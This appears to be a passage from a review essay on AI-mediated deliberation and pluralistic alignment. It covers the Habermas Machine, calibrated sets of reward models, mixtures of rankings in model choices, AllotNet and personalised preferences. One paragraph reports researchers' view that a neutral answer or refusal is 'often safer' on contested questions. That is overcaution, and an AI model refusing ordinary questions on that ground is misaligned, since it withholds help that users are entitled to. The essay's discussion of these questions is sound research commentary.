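At α = 0 this is the ordinary average, which the researchers call utilitarian. As α grows, low scores count for more, and in the limit only the least satisfied person counts. The researchers call that limit extreme Rawlsian, because Rawls judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare. If three people's predicted scores are 7, 6 and 2 for one statement and 5, 5 and 4 for another, the utilitarian rule picks the first (an average of 5 against 4.67) and the Rawlsian rule picks the second (a minimum of 4 against 2).

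The choice of rule made no reliable difference to the average or the lowest rating. Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing statements by the average already took account of dissenters. The 16 candidates may also have seldom forced a choice between pleasing most people and not upsetting one person. The rule would probably matter more on abortion.

People preferred the system's statements to those of the same language model given only instructions or examples more than 70% of the time. They also preferred their favourite of its statements to their favourite of the other members' opinions 65% of the time, though this was an easier test because people hadn't written those opinions to win agreement. About half the rounds began with people on both sides of the question, and in 40.8% of these, everyone at least mildly agreed with the same statement from the system.

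The researchers also left out one or two people's opinions without telling the group. Those people rated their agreement with the resulting statements about half a point lower on the seven-point scale, but rated the statements' quality about the same. So the statements depended on what the particular members had written.

One example, which the researchers picked at random from the divided rounds, shows how a statement meant to win agreement can leave out what someone wanted. Asked about speed limits, one person wanted lower limits in built-up areas, another wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths, and a third was content with the current limits. The statement described current limits as appropriate and recommended stricter enforcement near schools and more education about fuel and pollution. It addressed the second person's concern about pollution but did not recommend the lower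 limits they wanted.

### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a successor, the Habermas Machine, in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. The machine turns the predicted scores into rankings and holds a simulated election among the candidate statements, using a voting rule that near-identical statements cannot distort. People then criticise the winning statement in writing, and the machine revises it.

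Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain the change from scores to rankings. Combining scores assumes that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared, and it rewards people who exaggerate. Rankings avoid both problems but, like pairwise comparisons, don't show how strongly people feel.

In one experiment, a member of each group acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing a statement the others preferred. The groups chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, so this result is weak evidence about how the machine compares with skilled human mediators. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no more likely to include the minority's view.

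People's opinions also moved, widening the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question by about eight points. That is equivalent to roughly one person in 25 crossing from the smaller side to the larger. The gap did not change in other groups that only read and rated each other's opinions. This is a little discouraging for Stout, who hoped people would learn from each other's reasons, but these participants couldn't reply to one another or ask questions. The people who used the machine never spoke to each other either.

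Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the machine's first statements, which rose to 36% after the round of criticism.

In a separate test, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population discussed nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change, as Donagan would have expected of people who think they already have the principles they need.

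Because a language model writes the statements, its leanings could have caused these shifts. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further towards a proposal when more of their statements leaned that way. They found a positive but not statistically reliable link. The test covered only about 125 group discussions, so the language model may still have had a modest influence.

### A creole, a platitude or an invented language

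People can accept a statement without believing it. Tessler and colleagues use "common ground" as linguists do, to mean propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation. A participant may also endorse a statement because it fairly describes a remaining disagreement.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that high rankings can't show whether people have integrated their views or merely found the wording acceptable. It proposes a test modelled on the Deliberative Reason Index, which checks whether people who agree about the relevant considerations also agree, to a similar degree, about what to do. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a further objection from Volpe, who argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus. If Volpe is right, the Habermas Machine optimises for something Habermas did not recommend, though people may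 still find the machine useful.

The statements are probably not all platitudes, because people whose opinions the system had not read agreed with them less, and a platitude should please both groups equally. But Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They suggest dividing 1,000 residents among 100 virtual tables, finding common ground at each, and then merging the tables' statements in stages. People could inspect every stage, but each merger could also drop points on which they still disagree.

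The statements are closest to a pidgin that one group uses for one exchange. They aren't an Esperanto, because they draw on the participants' own opinions, or a creole, because nobody keeps using them. Rival camps accept them fairly well, at least on policy questions. Neither study tested whether a group's statements on linked questions, such as ventilators and lethal drugs, are consistent, or whether people could use one statement to predict the next.

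Newer systems use AI to stand in for people in deliberation. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) builds a statement piece by piece, using preferences supplied by language models. It aims to guarantee that no group, given its proportional influence, could obtain an outcome that all its members prefer. *Habermolt* (2026) gives participants AI representatives because people have limited time to read, write and return to a discussion. Its results therefore depend on how faithfully the representatives reflect the participants. *The Deliberative Deficit* cites a 2025 study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri in which off-the-shelf language models consistently fell short of the people they were supposed to match.

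*Agora* (2026) instead has people practise finding consensus with AI personas based on real people's views. This is closer to Stout's view, since a moral language needs speakers who can use it without a mediator.

### Several reward functions instead of one

Reward models can also preserve people's disagreements. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of reward functions and give each one a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the functions that score one answer higher have a combined weight equal to the share of annotators who prefer that answer. If 60% of annotators favour the permissive answer on assisted dying, functions with 60% of the weight should score it higher. The calibration error is the average squared difference between the combined weight and the share of annotators.

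Three functions would be enough to represent the hundred annotators who ranked four answers. Each would match one camp's ranking, and their weights would be 34%, 33% and 33%. Together they would reproduce the share of annotators preferring each answer in every pair, including the shares that form the majority cycle, which no single set of scores can fit.

A few functions can represent a large population for the same reason that a small poll can. If a developer could copy the preferences of 25 randomly chosen annotators, the expected squared error would be at most 1 / (4 × 25), or 0.01, a typical error of ten percentage points or less. But real annotators reveal only some of their preferences, and the researchers prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set of functions is computationally intractable in general. They instead approximate one by training a reward model on the share of annotators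 who preferred each answer, training the next on the remaining errors, adjusting the weights, and repeating.

The researchers tried this on four datasets. Human annotators supplied the choices in three (MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and a set of Reddit summaries), and models supplied the scores in the fourth, PersonalLLM. On prompts kept out of training, sets of two to four reward models had a lower calibration error than any single function could achieve. The error mostly stopped falling at about six models.

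The best single function in this comparison always ranks the majority's answer higher. On a pair that splits annotators 60 to 40, its squared error is 0.4², or 0.16, whereas two equally weighted functions that disagree have an error of only 0.01. But the measure counts only which answer a function ranks higher, so it ignores that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict a 60% share from the gap between two scores. Halpern and colleagues justify the measure by arguing that later training depends mostly on the order of the scores. That is reasonable, but the result does not show that several functions predict the share of annotators who prefer each answer better than one Bradley–Terry model does.

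Calibration also doesn't show that each function represents a real group's standard. The researchers say that many different populations fit the same comparisons. In the assisted-dying example, suppose 33 members of the autonomy camp moved the neutral answer above A, while the 33 members of the relief camp moved A above the neutral answer. Every pairwise share would stay the same, but the neutral answer would become the favourite of 33 people instead of none.

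The same problem arises between questions. Even if every annotator were consistent, a calibrated set of reward functions could match the share of annotators giving each answer on all three questions about ventilators and lethal drugs while a third of its functions encoded the contradictory majority view. To prevent this, a developer would need to know which choices came from the same person.

Developers may also want to remove functions that conflict with most people's judgments unusually often. Halpern and colleagues prove that they can do so without losing much calibration. Such a function might reflect bad data or malice, but it might also be the only one that represents the views of a small religious minority, so deciding which functions to remove requires a moral judgment.

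Halpern and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could use the finished set of reward functions to show different answers side by side, pick the function that suits a user, or choose one at random according to the weights. They add that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested questions. A chatbot using this method to preserve disagreement may therefore still give a neutral answer about assisted dying.

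### Mixtures of rankings

A language model's choices may also follow more than one standard. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven openly available models to choose repeatedly between pairs of items. In one task, based on the Moral Machine, the models chose which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Such cycles were too strong for random error around a single ranking to explain.

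The researchers therefore assumed that a model draws one of several rankings each time it chooses:

P(i over j) = sum over k of π(k) × [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × BT(k, i, j)]

Here π(k) is the chance of drawing ranking k, α(k) is the chance that the choice is then a coin toss, and BT(k, i, j) is the Bradley–Terry probability from that ranking's scores. The researchers hid every comparison for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the hidden choices. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single ranking, and some of the largest gains were on the Moral Machine task.

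This doesn't prove that the models hold several moral outlooks. The mixture also predicted better on a factual task, comparing the half-lives of isotopes. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Population is not a matter of values, so a mixture can describe confusion as well as pluralism. The researchers also admit that they have no independent confirmation that the rankings they inferred are real.

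They fitted the same formula to choices people had made on the Moral Machine website. One ranking, which favored children and pregnant women, accounted for 59% of the choices. Another, which favored doctors and executives, accounted for 26%, and the remaining 15% followed a third pattern. A single ranking, similar to the 59% one, was enough to describe the choices of Google's Gemma 4 31B. If Gemma 4's training pooled people with views like these, the model seems to have learned the largest group's standard rather than a shared language or an average. But this is only one model, and nobody outside Google knows what its annotators believed. The tests on hidden choices covered only language models, so they don't show that a mixture predicts human annotators better.

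*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained people had labelled for moral themes such as care, loyalty and purity. A classifier that treated all annotators alike scored 62.6 out of 100 at predicting their individual labels, on a measure that balances missed labels against false ones. Adding a component for each annotator raised the score to 72.8. Adjusting only for how readily each person used each label gave 66.8, so part of the gain came from those differences and the rest from more complicated differences in how they labelled.

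Annotators therefore have stable ways of reading moral language, which is evidence that their disagreement isn't just noise. But they were judging which values a tweet expressed, and two people can agree that a tweet appeals to purity while disagreeing about whether purity matters.

### AllotNet and the division of a budget

Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, applies a related idea to humanitarian aid, where somebody must decide who gets help first when there is not enough for everyone. Nowak argues that a single reward fitted to the judgments of many cultures "could return a rule none of them holds", which is nearly the definition of an incoherent average. AllotNet instead learns eight weightings of seven ethical criteria, plus smaller terms for features such as the type of recipient. It scores an option as

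score = sum over k of g(k) × (B(k) · x) + 0.3 × correction

where x describes the option, B(k) is one of the eight weightings and g(k) is its share for the person making the choice. A small network called a gate sets these shares from facts such as the person's assigned role, language and country, and how quickly they answer. The correction comes from another small network, which catches patterns that the weightings miss.

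The gate blends the weightings instead of picking one, so each person gets a single averaged weighting, apart from the correction. Two people with opposed principles but the same role, language, country and habits would get the same blend. AllotNet can separate standards only if they correlate with something in the gate's inputs.

AllotNet has been trained only on synthetic choices. Nowak generated 98 million usable choices from an invented population with known moral types, then checked whether the model recovered them. The model got the order of the criteria exactly right and sorted the simulated people into their types moderately well, scoring 0.671 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The test shows that the method can find eight standards when they exist, but it can't show that real people hold standards of this kind.

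AllotNet also has to combine its standards eventually, because the same money can't go to two households. The component that divides the aid budget uses one weight for each criterion. A person can change those weights and review the resulting queue, and the system isn't allowed to reject anyone by itself. Somebody still has to choose the final weights, but keeping the standards apart during training makes that choice visible.

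### Personal values or common ones

A chatbot has no fixed budget to divide, so it can give different people different answers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that it should, because training on pooled preferences serves a hypothetical average user and satisfies everyone only in part. Gârbacea reports gains of 15% to 30% from personalising models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised text tasks. Those gains are better evidence that personalisation can match a user's habits and style than that it can match a moral outlook.

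Critics reply that people need shared standards to hold AI systems to account, and that a chatbot that behaves differently for each user is hard to audit. A model that knows someone's values could also manipulate that person, or confirm their beliefs until they stop encountering other views. The last danger is the most serious for Stout's project, because a chatbot that always speaks from within the user's own tradition removes some of the contact from which a moral creole could grow.

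Gârbacea accepts these risks and proposes "bounded personalization", in which tone and level of detail may vary freely but factual accuracy and protection of others from harm must be the same for everyone. On value-laden topics, a model may adapt to the user if it does so openly, leaves the user in control and includes other viewpoints. Her best reply to the critics is that pooled training also shapes people's opinions, by making them more alike. She cites a finding that extensive use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions.

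This reply works well against the view that a single shared model is neutral by default. It works less well for assisted dying, because the camps disagree about where the boundary lies. The autonomy camp thinks the decision mainly concerns the patient, so a model may reasonably adapt to the patient's values. The sanctity camp thinks a doctor who gives the drug wrongs someone, and Gârbacea says a model's treatment of harm to others must not depend on the user. Personalisation therefore needs some common ground first, and she suggests settling such boundaries through transparent deliberation.

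People who favour personalisation can answer that common ground may not exist. Even on fairly mild policy questions, DeepMind's 2022 system failed to reach unanimous agreement in most of the divided rounds. When people don't agree, a developer who insists on one standard will probably give users the majority's standard or a neutral answer. Neither would help much if a Catholic wanted to think through her church's teaching on the end of life.

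How much a model should seek agreement or keep standards apart depends on what the user is asking for. A chatbot can explain Catholic teaching to anyone who asks without settling whether it is true. A hospital writing its rules on assisted dying has to choose one policy for all its patients, so it needs something like the Habermas Machine, a vote or both. A family asking what they should do for a patient is the hardest case. An answer in the family's own moral terms would probably help them most, but the patient may not share those terms.
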